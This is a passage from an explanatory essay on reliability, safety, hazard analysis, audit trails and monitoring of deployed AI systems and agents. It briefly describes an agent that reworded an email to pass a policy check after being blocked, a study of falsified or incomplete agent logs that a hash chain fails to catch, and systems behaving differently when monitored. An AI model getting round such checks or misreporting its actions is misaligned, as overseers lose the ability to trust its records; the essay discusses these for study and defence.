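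Involvement also had drawbacks. Participants who worked on both stages reported a heavier mental load. Users were less confident about the stages they had worked on and no better at telling which plans to trust. At least 90% of those who could not edit the plan for a television repair trusted it, although it was flawed.

The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, which is far weaker than the models behind current agents. A better model would presumably write fewer bad plans, so users would have less to fix and their edits would be more likely to make a good plan worse. That makes routine editing harder to justify, but an undo button and a way to return to the plan would still be useful when something goes wrong.

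### Explaining a decision or exploring it

Guideline 11 is that a system should explain its actions, and the practitioners in Microsoft's test found it among the guidelines that products broke most often. A shopping site gave no reason for its recommendations. One navigation app called its suggestion the "best route" without saying by what measure, while another labelled its choice as the fastest. Even that short label lets a driver who wants to avoid tolls see that the app chose the route by a different measure.

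Some products don't need to explain their results. Amershi and colleagues cite research suggesting that explanations matter less where mistakes do little harm, as in music recommendations. They also point out that a search engine company has a reason to withhold explanations, because website owners would use them to manipulate their ranking.

An explanation of this kind comes after the decision. Shneiderman puts more weight on preventing confusion, with a comprehensible interface that lets people explore the possible decisions themselves. A booking agent that explains its choice might report that it picked the 6.40 flight because it was the cheapest. An explorable version would show all the flights by price and departure time, with a slider for the earliest acceptable departure. A user who moves the slider to nine o'clock sees that the later flight costs £35 more, so they know why the agent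 chose the early one and can change the choice on the same screen.

Exploration suits decisions that depend on a few inputs and that software can recalculate immediately. It is much less practical for a run of several hundred steps, where the user can't try out alternatives to each step and needs to be told why the agent dropped one hotel for another. The user also can't tell from a slider that the fares are out of date. Explanations don't guarantee that users will avoid errors either. He and colleagues note that explanations have reduced over-reliance on AI in some settings, but not consistently. A designer can combine explanation and exploration by giving a short reason first and letting the user open the alternatives behind it.

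## How reliability relates to safety

An AI system can follow every rule of good interface design, do exactly what its makers specified, and still harm someone. Engineers define reliability as the probability that a part meets its specification under given conditions and over a given time. Safety is freedom from unacceptable harm. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, warn against equating the two. An engineer can judge a valve's reliability by examining the valve, but judging whether the plant is safe requires knowing what the valve is connected to and how people run the plant.

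Neither reliability nor safety implies the other. The specification for a hospital's scan-reading software might require it to flag every bleed above a certain size. If it does so 99.9% of the time, it is highly reliable, yet a patient with a smaller bleed could die because a doctor took the missing flag to mean the scan was clear. If the software instead crashed every morning and the radiologists read all the scans themselves, it would be unreliable but need not cause any harm.

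The same goes for people. An operator who ignores the written procedure is unreliable in the engineer's sense, but Dulac and colleagues point to many operators who prevented accidents by doing so. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, operators contributed to the accident by following their training. Reliability and safety can also conflict. A machine that shuts down at the first doubtful sensor reading is safer for the people near it, but it more often fails to do its job.

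### Parts in series and spare parts

Parts are in series when the system needs all of them to work. Their reliabilities multiply:

R = R₁ × R₂ × … × Rₙ

An agent with a 99% chance of getting each step right finishes a 20-step task 82% of the time and a 100-step task 37% of the time. This calculation assumes that the agent never repairs an earlier mistake, so it underestimates how often agents that check their own work succeed.

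Redundant parts do the same job, and the system fails only if all of them fail. Here the failure probabilities multiply:

F = F₁ × F₂ × … × Fₙ

Two pumps that each fail once in 100 demands should fail together once in 10,000. This holds only if the failures are independent. The general rule for two parts is

F = F₁ × (probability that part 2 fails, given that part 1 has failed)

If the second pump fails in half the cases where the first one does, perhaps because they share a power supply, the pair fails once in 200 demands, so the spare pump only halves the risk. The formula for parts in series also assumes independence, but when that assumption is wrong, the formula usually overestimates the risk of failure, because linked failures tend to occur in the same runs.

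Engineers call these linked breakdowns common-mode failures. Dulac and colleagues describe an airliner that lost oil pressure in all three engines at once because mechanics had left the rubber seals off the oil plugs in every engine. Software is especially prone to such failures because two copies of a program contain the same design errors, so a second copy gives no protection against them. Leveson's *The Role of Software in Spacecraft Accidents* recounts the first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket in 1996, when the main guidance computer and its backup received the same unexpected value and both shut down, as their designers intended. The rocket broke up and exploded.

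The formulas can also give managers false comfort. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), a paper on what AI developers could learn from industrial disasters, describes organisations that multiply several small failure probabilities and then ignore the risk because the result is tiny. Some of those probabilities are the manufacturer's own claims, and they often hold only if the equipment is properly maintained.

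### A human reviewer as a spare part

A person who checks an AI system's decisions is a redundant part, so the same arithmetic applies. Take a hypothetical system that makes 10,000 decisions, 200 of them wrong. To find out how good the reviewer is, a manager plants known errors among the cases, and the reviewer misses 10% of them. The manager expects this many errors to get through:

10,000 × 0.02 × 0.10 = 20

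But the system's real errors may look more plausible than the planted ones. If the same reviewer misses half of them, the result is five times as bad:

10,000 × 0.02 × 0.50 = 100

The manager used the miss rate for planted errors, but the formula needs the miss rate for the errors that this system makes. The second rate might be higher for several reasons, even though the reviewer is as careful as before. A blurred scan is hard for both the software and the doctor to read. A language model writes its mistakes in the same fluent prose as everything else. The reviewer may also suffer from automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, which makes the reviewer's judgment depend on the machine's output.

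Adding another reviewer has the same weakness. If the two reviewers were independent and equally good at spotting planted errors, the expected 20 missed errors would fall to 2. But if the second reviewer looks at the same screen and misses 80% of what the first one missed, the actual 100 falls only to 80. A doctor who reads the scan before seeing the software's answer is a more useful second check than one who reads it afterwards.

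The manager can find the real rate by thoroughly investigating a random sample of approved decisions. If 100 errors got through, a sample of 1,000 should contain about ten, and if 20 got through, about two. The investigation needs a better standard than the reviewer's opinion, such as what later turned out to be wrong with the patient.

Even the correct figure is only a count of errors. A hundred misspelt addresses may do less harm than one tenfold overdose.

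### A crash with no broken part

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued in *Engineering a Safer World* that accidents can happen even when every part works as specified, because the parts interact in ways nobody planned for. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) draws seven lessons for AI from the book, beginning with "High reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety."

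The Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost on 3 December 1999, is one of Leveson's main examples. Each of its three legs had a magnetic sensor to detect when it touched the ground. The software had to stop the engines within 50 milliseconds of touchdown, or the lander might tip over. The sensors tended to produce a brief false signal when the legs unfolded during the descent. Engineers knew this, but the software requirements did not describe it, and the programmers did not allow for it. The software probably treated the false signal as a landing and shut down the engines when it began to act on the sensor data at a height of 40 metres. The lander hit the surface at 22 metres per second. A backup computer running the same program would also have shut down the engines.

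Nobody can confirm this, because the lander sent no data during its descent. JPL's *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000), from the NASA laboratory that managed the project, expresses little doubt about the probable cause but does not rule out others. It also says that the software did not behave as intended, which complicates Leveson's claim that it performed correctly. Leveson herself mentions a general requirement to guard against premature touchdown signals, so the software seems to have met its detailed requirements but not this broader one. Better testing might have revealed the problem. According to testimony in SpaceNews' *Mars Program Independent Assessment Team*, engineers wired the touchdown sensors wrongly for the system test and did not repeat the test.

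A reliable lander would have been a safe one if its requirements had covered everything a safe landing needs, so a critic could say that Leveson has only moved the failure from the machine to the specification. But engineers never have complete requirements, and Leveson reports that almost all the software-related accidents she knows of happened because software did the wrong thing, not because it stopped working.

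The gap is wider in machine learning, where the specification may be little more than a set of examples and a score. Kroll and colleagues cite a model that chose patients for extra care by predicting the cost of their treatment, which its developers used as a stand-in for how ill they were. Black patients in the United States spend less on healthcare than others with equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated their needs. It could have done so even if it had predicted costs perfectly. They therefore class benchmark results, including those for safety or fairness, as properties of a component. They consider good results necessary but not sufficient to establish that a system is safe.

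### A hazard analysis of the scan reader

Leveson's method for finding such problems in advance is Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). It starts from the harm and works back through the commands that could cause it, whether or not anything breaks, whereas older methods mostly examine how each part might fail. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) sets out four stages, which a hospital could apply to its scan-reading software as follows.

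The analysts begin with losses and hazards. One loss is a patient dying because treatment came too late. A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss if conditions outside the system are bad enough. An example is a scan with a bleed waiting unread past the time when treatment would help. A model that misses the bleed is only one possible cause of that state. The analysts then reverse the hazard to get a safety constraint, which here might be that no scan with a bleed may wait unread for more than 30 minutes.

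They then draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what gives commands and what information comes back. The software controls the order of the queue. The radiologist controls the report and sees the image, the flags and the patient's history. The safety team decides whether the software runs and relies on alert rates and whatever corrections the radiologists report.

In the third stage, the analysts take each command and consider four ways in which it could be unsafe.

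| Command | Not given | Given when harmful | Given at the wrong time | Lasts too long or stops too soon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The software moves a scan up the queue | A scan with a bleed stays behind 40 others | So many healthy scans move up that a real bleed moves down | The scan moves up after the radiologist has printed the list | The urgent mark expires before anyone reads the scan |
| The safety team suspends the software | The software keeps running after its error rate has doubled | The night staff don't know, and still expect urgent scans to come first | The team acts weeks after the first reports | The software returns before anyone has fixed the fault |

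Finally, they look for possible causes of each unsafe command. The software might leave a scan at the back of the queue because the model missed the bleed, and a more accurate model would help prevent that. But a network upgrade might also send scans from one machine to a folder the software does not read. The radiologist would see no flag and assume the software had found nothing. The software would still give correct answers for every scan it received, so its measured accuracy would not change.

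Two further constraints follow from this. The list must show which scans the software has not analysed, and no scan, flagged or not, may wait more than 30 minutes. The time limit would protect patients even if the model were poor, and in this sense high reliability is not necessary for safety. It would also require enough radiologists on duty at night, so an analysis of software can lead to staffing requirements.

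### Hazard analysis in AI so far

In Dobbe's summary, a controller, whether a person or a machine, needs a goal that includes the safety constraints, ways to affect and observe the process, and an adequate model of how the process works. Leveson holds that accidents often occur when this model no longer matches the process, as when the radiologist assumes that no flag means a clean result.

Dobbe applies these conditions to the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud. Many fell deep into debt and had to sell their homes. The Dutch data protection authority found that officials had used a risk classification system. In Dobbe's analysis, the system relied on illegitimate inputs, did not account for how a false accusation affects a family, and had no safeguards. If its designers had counted wrongful accusation as a loss, they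 would have needed to give families a proper way to contest one. However, Dobbe wrote this after the scandal, when it was much easier to identify the losses that the designers should have considered.

Mylius found that the published safety frameworks of the companies building the most advanced models mention workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts, but no systematic method of finding hazards. He then applied STPA to a published safety argument for an AI agent used inside an AI company, and concluded that STPA identifies causes that less structured methods may miss. His demonstration cannot show how many of those causes a good workshop would have found. Dobbe (2025), in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, makes a similar criticism of the International AI Safety Report.

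The best figures that Mylius cites come from a pilot at Google on the reliability of its services. It needed only two engineers, who worked part-time for five months and found defects. Google judged, with hindsight, that the analysis would probably have prevented at least four major incidents if the company had done it at the start.

Mylius also expects language models to take over part of the analysis, which creates a new system to analyse. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) describes a hazard analysis tool built around a language model and applies STPA to the tool itself. The controllers in the analysis included the model, the software that validates its output, and the engineer on call. The analysis found that the tool could fail to log a call to the model, attribute two results to different versions of the model without notifying anyone, or email a report that still contained validation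 errors. A more accurate model would not fix any of these faults, because they lie in the software around it.

### Fifteen recommendations and a missing one

Shneiderman distinguishes reliability, safety and trustworthiness partly by who is responsible for each. *Governance Structures for Human-Centered AI* (Shneiderman, 2020) lists five recommendations each for software teams, the organisations they work in, and the industry as a whole. He prefers "trustworthy" to "trusted" because people sometimes trust systems that don't deserve it.

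| Team: reliability | Organisation: safety | Industry: trustworthiness |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Audit trails and analysis tools | 6. Leadership commitment to safety | 11. Government intervention and regulation |
| 2. Software engineering workflows | 7. Hiring and training oriented to safety | 12. External audits by accounting firms |
| 3. Verification and validation testing | 8. Extensive reporting of failures and near misses | 13. Insurance companies that compensate for AI failures |
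| 4. Bias testing | 9. Internal review boards for problems and future plans | 14. Non-governmental and civil society organisations |
| 5. Explainable user interfaces | 10. Alignment with industry standards | 15. Professional organisations and research institutes |

The five recommendations for organisations don't include hazard analysis. A review board that considers future plans comes closest, but the recommendation doesn't include a method for finding hazards. Reports of failures and near misses (events that could have caused harm but did not) arrive only after something has gone wrong. A hospital could adopt all five recommendations and not notice that a missing flag has two meanings until a patient had waited too long. Dulac and colleagues blame some serious accidents on organisations that replaced a full hazard analysis with something cheaper and less rigorous.

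Dulac and colleagues rank spare parts and added protection systems among the least effective and most expensive ways to make a system safe. They prefer to remove the hazard, for example by simplifying the design or using a harmless material. Those are engineering decisions, but Shneiderman's scheme makes engineers responsible for reliability and managers responsible for safety. He recommends interlocks elsewhere, so he evidently doesn't think engineers should ignore safety, but a company that took his table literally might never ask them to redesign anything.

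Hazard analysis is not enough either, as the loss of the Mars Polar Lander shows. Before the landing, more than 50 senior experts drew up a fault tree, a diagram of how failures could combine to cause a loss. It included a premature signal from the touchdown sensors, but the contractor's description of its software design and testing satisfied the experts. JPL had asked for a lander at about half the cost of the previous one, and its managers could see little of the contractor's work.

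Other accidents followed the same course. Before a Titan rocket launched in 1999, engineers noticed and reported faulty readings from its software. Nobody seems to have taken them seriously, and the rocket left a military satellite in a useless orbit. In Leveson's study of five spacecraft losses, complacency led to most of the other causes. So Shneiderman is right that safety depends on culture, because culture largely determines whether anyone acts on a warning. But his team column needs a sixth item, an analysis that produces the warnings.

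### Are some accidents unavoidable?

The sociologist Charles Perrow doubted that any amount of analysis or good management could make certain systems safe. His theory of normal accidents, developed after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, concerns systems with two properties. They have interactive complexity, meaning that their parts can affect each other in ways that operators don't expect or can't quickly understand, and they are tightly coupled, meaning that a change in one part spreads rapidly to others. Perrow argued that such systems will have accidents that nobody can foresee or prevent, and that people should not build them where an accident would be catastrophic. Extra safety devices may make things worse by adding complexity. In 1966, a piece of zirconium installed as a safety feature in the Fermi reactor in Michigan broke off and blocked the flow of coolant, and part of the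 core melted.

Researchers on high-reliability organisations took a more hopeful view after studying aircraft carriers, air traffic control, power grids and firefighting teams. These seemed to do dangerous work with few accidents, which the researchers attributed to four habits. Leaders gave priority to both safety and performance. People on the spot could act without waiting for orders; even the lowest-ranking sailor could abort a landing. The organisations studied accidents and near misses, and they used plenty of redundancy. Shneiderman's recommendations for organisations have much in common with the first and third habits.

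Dulac and colleagues, who have their own method to promote, reject both positions. They reply to Perrow that engineers can improve safety by reducing complexity and loosening coupling, as well as by adding redundancy. They add that engineers don't need to predict every accident, since a ship can carry lifeboats even if nobody has listed all the ways it might sink. They object that the other school studied relatively simple systems. Air traffic control is safe largely because its designers divided the sky into separate sectors and kept aircraft far enough apart for controllers to correct mistakes. An aircraft carrier in peacetime can delay flights in bad weather, yet its rate of landing accidents is still relatively high.

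Dulac and colleagues seem to have the better argument here, because the same remedy can work in one system and fail in another. A department that reads scans one patient at a time has some slack, so a second reader or a correction an hour later may still help. Several AI agents that share accounts and act within seconds of each other are much closer to the tightly coupled systems Perrow described. Adding another reviewer would probably help them less than loosening the coupling by saving emails as drafts and holding payments for a day.

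Junior sailors may abort a landing but may not order one. This is safe because the aircraft can usually go round again. Stopping an AI system can do more harm. If someone suspends the scan reader at midnight without telling the night staff, the staff will keep working through a queue that nobody has sorted.

### Measuring the reliability of agents

Most tests of agents report the average share of tasks completed. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) argues that this average hides much of what users need to know. Suppose two agents each complete 80% of their tasks. One always succeeds at the same 80 tasks in 100, so its users can learn which tasks to give it. The other has an 80% chance of success on every task, and nobody can predict which attempts will fail. Over five attempts at a task, the second agent has a 99.97% chance of succeeding at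 least once but only a 33% chance of succeeding every time. These figures come from applying the earlier formulas for redundant parts and parts in series to repeated runs.

Rabanser and colleagues capture this difference by scoring the consistency of outcomes on each task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed, and averaging the scores over all tasks. The first agent scores 1 and the second 0.36. The team tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on 165 general assistant tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 airline customer service tasks from another, τ-bench. They had dropped another 24 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in them.

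| Quality | How they measured it | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Ran each task five times and compared the results, actions and costs | Outcomes varied a lot in all models, and small models were often as consistent as large ones or more so |
| Robustness | Made tools fail, changed data formats and reworded instructions, then compared accuracy with normal runs | Most models coped with failures and new formats, but many did worse when the wording changed |
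| Predictability | Asked the agent how confident it was after each task and compared this with the result | Confidence matched average success better in recent models, but on GAIA it was no better at separating successes from failures |

Overall reliability, the average of these three scores, improved only slightly across models released over 24 months. It rose moderately on the airline tasks and hardly at all on GAIA. The study used two benchmarks and one way of running the agents on each, so other tasks or software could give different results.

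Rabanser and colleagues use the word "reliability" somewhat differently from engineers in this study. An agent that fails every time gets a perfect score for consistency, but its reliability in the engineering sense is zero. The average success rate, which they set aside, is closer to the engineering definition. They present their scores as a working measure rather than a new definition, and the scores are useful as long as people read them alongside accuracy.

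Rabanser and colleagues treat safety as a fourth dimension, by which they mean how often an agent breaks its rules and how serious the consequences are. They leave it out of the overall score because an average could hide a rare disaster:

Safety score = 1 − (probability of a violation × average severity of violations)

Another language model rates the severity of each violation, at 0.25 for low, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high. The newest models broke the rules much less often than older ones, and wrong charges or refunds were the most common violation. But an agent can still score well after a severe violation. One severe violation in 100 tasks gives a score of 0.99, the same as four minor ones. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) observes that most failures of agents are harmless and a few are catastrophic. A scale on which the worst failure counts only four times as much as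 a minor one cannot represent that. The paper also recommends testing whether an agent that acts on outside systems can recover from failures and whether people can govern it. These tests would be more useful to an overseer than a more precise measure of accuracy.

For oversight, the weak result on predictability may be the most important. If an agent reports the same confidence when it fails as when it succeeds, its reviewer can't use that confidence to decide what to check. Rabanser and colleagues call human review a "reliability backstop", and say that an agent which fails unpredictably on 10% of tasks may still be a useful assistant, but would be unacceptable working without review. Its usefulness as an assistant depends on how many of those failures the reviewer catches. The researchers suggest that organisations set minimum scores for consistency and safety before an agent leaves its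 trial period, and repeat the tests afterwards, since its reliability may decline unnoticed as databases and tools change.

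## Logs and measurements of a system in use

An organisation can notice that a system has become less reliable only if it records what the system does and compares those records with some standard. Shneiderman's first recommendation to software teams is to keep an audit trail, a time-ordered record of inputs, outputs and actions from which someone can reconstruct events. He models this on the flight recorder that investigators read after an air crash. Software can also calculate error rates from an AI system's records during everyday use and alert an overseer when they exceed a threshold, while there is still time to act.

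### What a useful record contains

*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes a hypothetical bank whose chatbot answers questions about mortgages. A customer follows its advice, then learns from the bank's underwriters that the mortgage is unsuitable for someone with their income. The transcript contains the bad advice, but the bank also needs to know which version of the model was running that day, what standing instructions and settings its engineers had chosen, and who had approved them. Without this information, nobody can tell whether the fault lay in the model, a hurried fix or an unauthorised release.

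The same holds for the hospital's scan reader and for an agent that sends email, though their records differ in detail.

| Part of the record | Scan-reading software | Agent that sends email |
|---|---|---|
| Input | A reference to the scan, and the scanner that made it | The user's request and the documents the agent read |
| Version | The model and its alert threshold | The model, its standing instructions and the descriptions of its tools |
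| Output or action | Marked regions, probability of bleeding, place in the queue | Every tool call, with details such as the recipient and the attachment |
| Permission | The patients and scans for which the hospital approved the software | The permission that covered each call, and who issued it |
| Human decision | The radiologist's report and any override | Approvals, refusals and edits |
| Result | The final diagnosis | The mail server's delivery record |

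A classifier such as the scan reader needs one log entry per case, but an agent's log must also keep the order of events, including failures. *Auditable Agents* (2026) describes a log that contains an email and a person's approval of it, but omits the agent's attempt to send an earlier version. A policy check blocked that version, and the agent changed the wording and tried again. An auditor who sees only the second attempt can't tell whether the agent followed the policy or found a way around it.

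Logs can easily leave out human decisions, since these often happen outside the AI software. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of inputs, outputs and errors miss many failures in how people delegate work to a system and oversee it. Ojewale and colleagues' second example is a clinic where software drafts the notes of each visit. The patient safety office discovers that several patients' follow-up was delayed after abnormal test results. It needs to know how often doctors accepted the drafts with hardly any changes, which a log of the drafts alone would not show.

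### Testing a claim against three logs

Companies often claim that a person approves everything important their agent does. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, shows how specific such a claim must be before anyone can check it. In Zhao's example, an imaginary firm states that "a person approves every external email". Zhao makes this testable by restating it for one month and one version of the firm's policy. For every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm in March, a person must first have approved a permission that names the recipient and the attachment.

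The agent, the server that issues permissions, and the mail gateway that all outgoing email passes through each write a log relevant to the claim. Zhao uses four invented emails to show what can happen when an auditor compares the three logs.

The first email is in order. The server recorded the approval at 10:02:11, and the gateway recorded delivery four seconds later, with the same recipient and attachment. For the second, the agent's chat window recorded that the user had clicked to confirm, but the server has no record of issuing permission. If the server's log is complete, this one email disproves the claim for the whole month. The auditor can't settle the third, because the firm lost the server's log for that hour while moving its storage. The fourth appears in the gateway's log but not in the agent's. A person could have used the same account, so the auditor doesn't know who sent it.

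One reliable exception disproves the claim, but confirming it requires evidence that the logs recorded every email. Zhao proves this for a simplified model in which the agent and the team running it may leave actions out of their log but never invent any. Real software can do both, so an auditor may need the independent logs even to confirm that a recorded action happened. No log can show whether the person who clicked understood what they were approving.

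The rewritten claim is also narrower, since it no longer covers emails without attachments. A customer reading the firm's original sentence would probably assume that it covers them.

### Making a log tamper-evident

Engineers usually protect a log with a hash chain. A hash is a short code that software computes from a piece of data, and it changes if anyone alters the data. Each entry's hash covers the entry itself and the hash before it:

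Hₙ = hash(Hₙ₋₁, entry n)

*SuperLocalMemory 4.0* (2026) describes a memory system for agents that hashes its log entries with SHA-256, a standard hash function. To check the log, the software recomputes every hash in order and reports a failure at the first mismatch. If someone changes entry 40, for example, its stored hash no longer matches the recomputed one.

Someone who controls the whole log can hide a change to entry 40 by recomputing every hash from that entry onwards. They can also delete the last ten entries, which leaves a shorter chain that is still valid. SuperLocalMemory keeps the chain's length and latest hash in a separate file, so a shortened log no longer matches. But that file is on the same machine, and an intruder could change both. Regularly sending the latest hash to another organisation gives stronger protection, because that organisation can later show that somebody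 has rewritten the chain.

A hash chain protects log entries only after the software has written them. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Hearsay* with aider, a program that runs a coding agent and logs its work. They added a hash chain to the log and then made aider write false records. In 14 runs aider left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The hash chain passed its check in all 28 runs.

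Records can also be wrong without anyone meaning to deceive. SWE-agent, a widely used program of the same kind, accepts only one tool call at a time. When a model sent several at once, the program rejected the reply and requested a single call, but saved neither the reply nor the rejection. In one set of 28 runs of the unmodified program, 19 of the saved records lacked tool calls that the model had made, and nothing in those records showed that calls were missing.

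Dai and colleagues could detect altered logs because their test environment kept a second log of everything that passed between the program and the model. They compared the two, counting anything missing from the program's log as an omission and anything found only there as a fabrication. In a test with rules fixed in advance, this comparison caught 64 of 66 deliberate alterations and flagged none of the 84 unaltered records. The runs were short coding tasks, and the researchers made the alterations themselves, so the method may do worse against someone with a reason to cheat.

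A second log helps only if it is independent of the first, because comparing the two proves little if one administrator can edit both. Independent logs seem to be rare. Dai and colleagues had a language model examine the source code of 16 agent frameworks and a second model check its work. Neither model found a framework that keeps a record outsiders can check without trusting the software that wrote it.

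### What Articles 12 and 72 require

From December 2027 at the earliest, *Article 12* of the European Union's AI Act will require high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and support monitoring by the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it.

The article specifies minimum log contents only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. Their logs must record when each use started and ended, the database searched, the input data that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. They need not include the model's version or inputs that produced no match. Omitting those inputs protects the privacy of passers-by, but may leave an investigator with no image to examine if the system fails to recognise someone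 it should have.

For all other high-risk systems, it is clear what the logs are for but not what they should contain. Zhao points out that a firm could record a great deal under Article 12 and still lack the records needed to settle a particular claim. Technical standards may fill some of this gap. In September 2026, the international standard on AI logging was a final draft, and its European counterpart was awaiting approval.

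*Article 72*, as published by activeMind.legal, requires providers to set up a monitoring system in proportion to the risks. They must actively collect and analyse performance data for as long as the AI system is in use, to check that it still meets the Act's requirements. Some of the data may come from deployers, so the maker of a scan reader may depend partly on what hospitals send back.

The European Commission was going to issue a binding template for providers' monitoring plans. In its 2026 amendment of the Act, the European Union dropped the binding version so that providers could fit the plan to their own organisation, and asked the Commission to publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027. A hospital and a bank need different plans, but the change also lets two makers of scan readers choose different measures and thresholds, which will make it harder for a regulator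 or a buyer to compare them.

### Privacy, storage and scattered records

Detailed logs help investigators but put the privacy of the people in them at risk. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), cite research showing that removing names may not keep users anonymous, because the time and details of an agent's actions can identify its user. Activity logs may also contain personal data that a company can't legally share without consent.

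Zhao recommends keeping only the fields needed to test a claim and limiting who can read them and for how long. In the email example, the logs hold a hash of each attachment instead of the attachment. An auditor can confirm that the agent sent the document a person approved, without reading it. But the auditor can't check a rule about content, such as a ban on disclosing patients' names, so an organisation has to decide which rules it will test before deciding what to delete.

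The storage a log needs depends heavily on how engineers write it. The scan reader's log can point to an image that the hospital already keeps. An agent's log grows faster, because the software often sends the model the whole history of the task at each step. Suppose each of 200 steps adds 1,000 tokens, the small units of text that a model processes. Saving only the new text takes 200,000 tokens, while saving the full input every time takes about 20 million. The shorter log holds the same information as long as nobody edits or summarises the history. Agent software often summarises long histories, and the log then has to include each summary, because the model received the summary as input.

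The records may also belong to several firms. In the clinic example, the vendor knows which model was running and the hospital knows what the doctors did with the model's drafts. Ojewale and colleagues note that such details are often spread over vendor documents, patient record systems, engineers' tools and email threads. They propose that every firm record events in a common format with shared identifiers, and they offer open-source software for this. The hospital could then connect a particular note to a particular model version, but only if it has the vendor's records, and it has to secure access to those in the contract.

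Some use of AI leaves no record with the organisation. An attendee at a NIST workshop mentioned staff who use AI services on their personal devices.

### Six kinds of monitoring

NIST's report AI 800-4, published in March 2026, attempts to map what organisations should measure once a system is in use. NIST held three online workshops in April and May 2025. Two were small, with 33 people from federal agencies and 26 outside experts, and the third had 157 attendees. NIST also reviewed 87 papers, starting with 23 and following citations. It then sorted statements from the workshops and papers into six categories of monitoring and a list of difficulties.

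The examples for the scan reader in this table are illustrations, while the categories and difficulties come from Rao and colleagues.

| Category | What it covers | Example for the scan reader | A difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended | Missed bleeds, compared with final diagnoses | Correct answers are late, expensive or unavailable |
| Operational | Whether the service runs consistently | Scans that never reached the software | Logs are scattered across many machines |
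| Human factors | How people interact with it, and the quality of its outputs | How often doctors override it | Researchers know little about how people and systems change each other |
| Security | Attacks and misuse | Attempts to tamper with images | A system may behave differently when monitored |
| Compliance | Laws, standards and terms of use | Use on children when the approval covers adults | The rules are complicated and keep changing |
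| Large-scale impacts | Wide effects on people | Whether some groups of patients wait longer for treatment | Nobody has settled how to measure the benefits |

The categories are useful because a system can do well in one while failing in another. Functionality monitoring would miss the misdirected scans in the earlier hazard analysis, but operational monitoring would find them by comparing the number of scans that left the scanners with the number that reached the software.

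Human factors came up more often in the workshops than in the papers Rao and colleagues reviewed, which focused more on security. They suggest that researchers may have neglected human factors. The difference could also reflect who came to the workshops, and a count of remarks doesn't measure how serious a problem is. Rao and colleagues worked from notes, not recordings, and their literature search ended in June 2025, before most of the agents now in use were released.

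Across all six categories, practitioners said they lacked trusted standards and often did not know what to measure. Some also did not know what would happen after an alarm, including one attendee who found it unclear "what the plan is for when an anomaly is detected". Gaube and colleagues define monitoring as comparing a system with benchmarks, such as a preset performance threshold. A threshold is of little use until the hospital also decides who receives the alarm and whether that person may suspend the software.

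Attendees asked for more guidance on field studies, which would show how monitoring works outside the laboratory. Such studies can be slow to arrange, and one attendee complained of waiting months for approval even when a study was exempt from the usual rules on human subjects.

### Detecting a change in the inputs

A change in a system's inputs is the easier kind of drift to detect, because nobody needs to know the right answers. A common measure is the population stability index (PSI), which compares how cases divide into groups now with how they divided before. For each group, the calculation is

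(new share − old share) × ln(new share ÷ old share)

and the index is the sum over all groups.

Suppose half of a hospital's scans used to come from scanner A and half from scanner B, and now 70% come from A and 30% from B. Scanner A adds 0.2 × ln(1.4), or about 0.07, to the index, and scanner B adds −0.2 × ln(0.6), or about 0.10, for a total of about 0.17. By a common rule of thumb, a value under 0.1 is a small change and a value over 0.25 is a large one, so this result would justify a closer look.

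The index is 0.17 whether the software's overall accuracy has stayed the same, fallen or risen. If the software is right on 95% of scans from either machine, its accuracy hasn't changed. If it is right on 90% of scans from A and 97% from B, its accuracy has fallen from 93.5% to 92.1%. If it is right on 97% from A and 90% from B, its accuracy has risen from 93.5% to 94.9%.

The index can also stay at zero while accuracy falls. If the hospital begins to treat very small bleeds that it used to leave alone, the scans may look the same, but the software now misses cases that matter. This drift changes how the scans relate to the right answers, so the hospital can detect it only by checking the software's output against those answers.

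Small samples cause false alarms. If a hospital sorts patients into ten age groups and compares 100 patients from last year with 100 from this year, chance alone will produce an average index of about 0.18. With 1,000 patients in each sample, the average is about 0.02. A hospital that tests dozens of characteristics every week will keep finding apparent changes unless it adjusts its thresholds for sample size.

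### Detecting a rise in errors

When the right answers are available, a hospital can track the errors directly. A simple daily threshold works badly, because a threshold low enough to catch a modest rise will often go off by chance. The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, adds up small excesses over several days:

S today = the larger of 0 and (S yesterday + observed error rate − baseline − k)

The baseline is the normal error rate, and k is an allowance that stops ordinary variation from building up in S. S can't fall below zero, so a long run of good days doesn't mask a later rise in errors.

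With a baseline of 5%, a k of 1.5 percentage points and an alarm threshold of 5 points, S grows by 8 − 5 − 1.5 = 1.5 points a day on average if the error rate rises to 8%. On the average path, S reaches 1.5, 3, 4.5 and then 6 points, which sets off the alarm on day 4.

This assumes that the hospital learns about each error on the same day. If it takes 30 days to establish what was wrong with a patient, the alarm comes on day 34. In a hospital that processes 100 scans a day, a rise of three percentage points means three extra errors daily, which adds up to 12 by day 4 and 102 by day 34. Better statistics can't remove most of this delay, but the hospital can shorten it by having a specialist promptly re-read a sample of scans.

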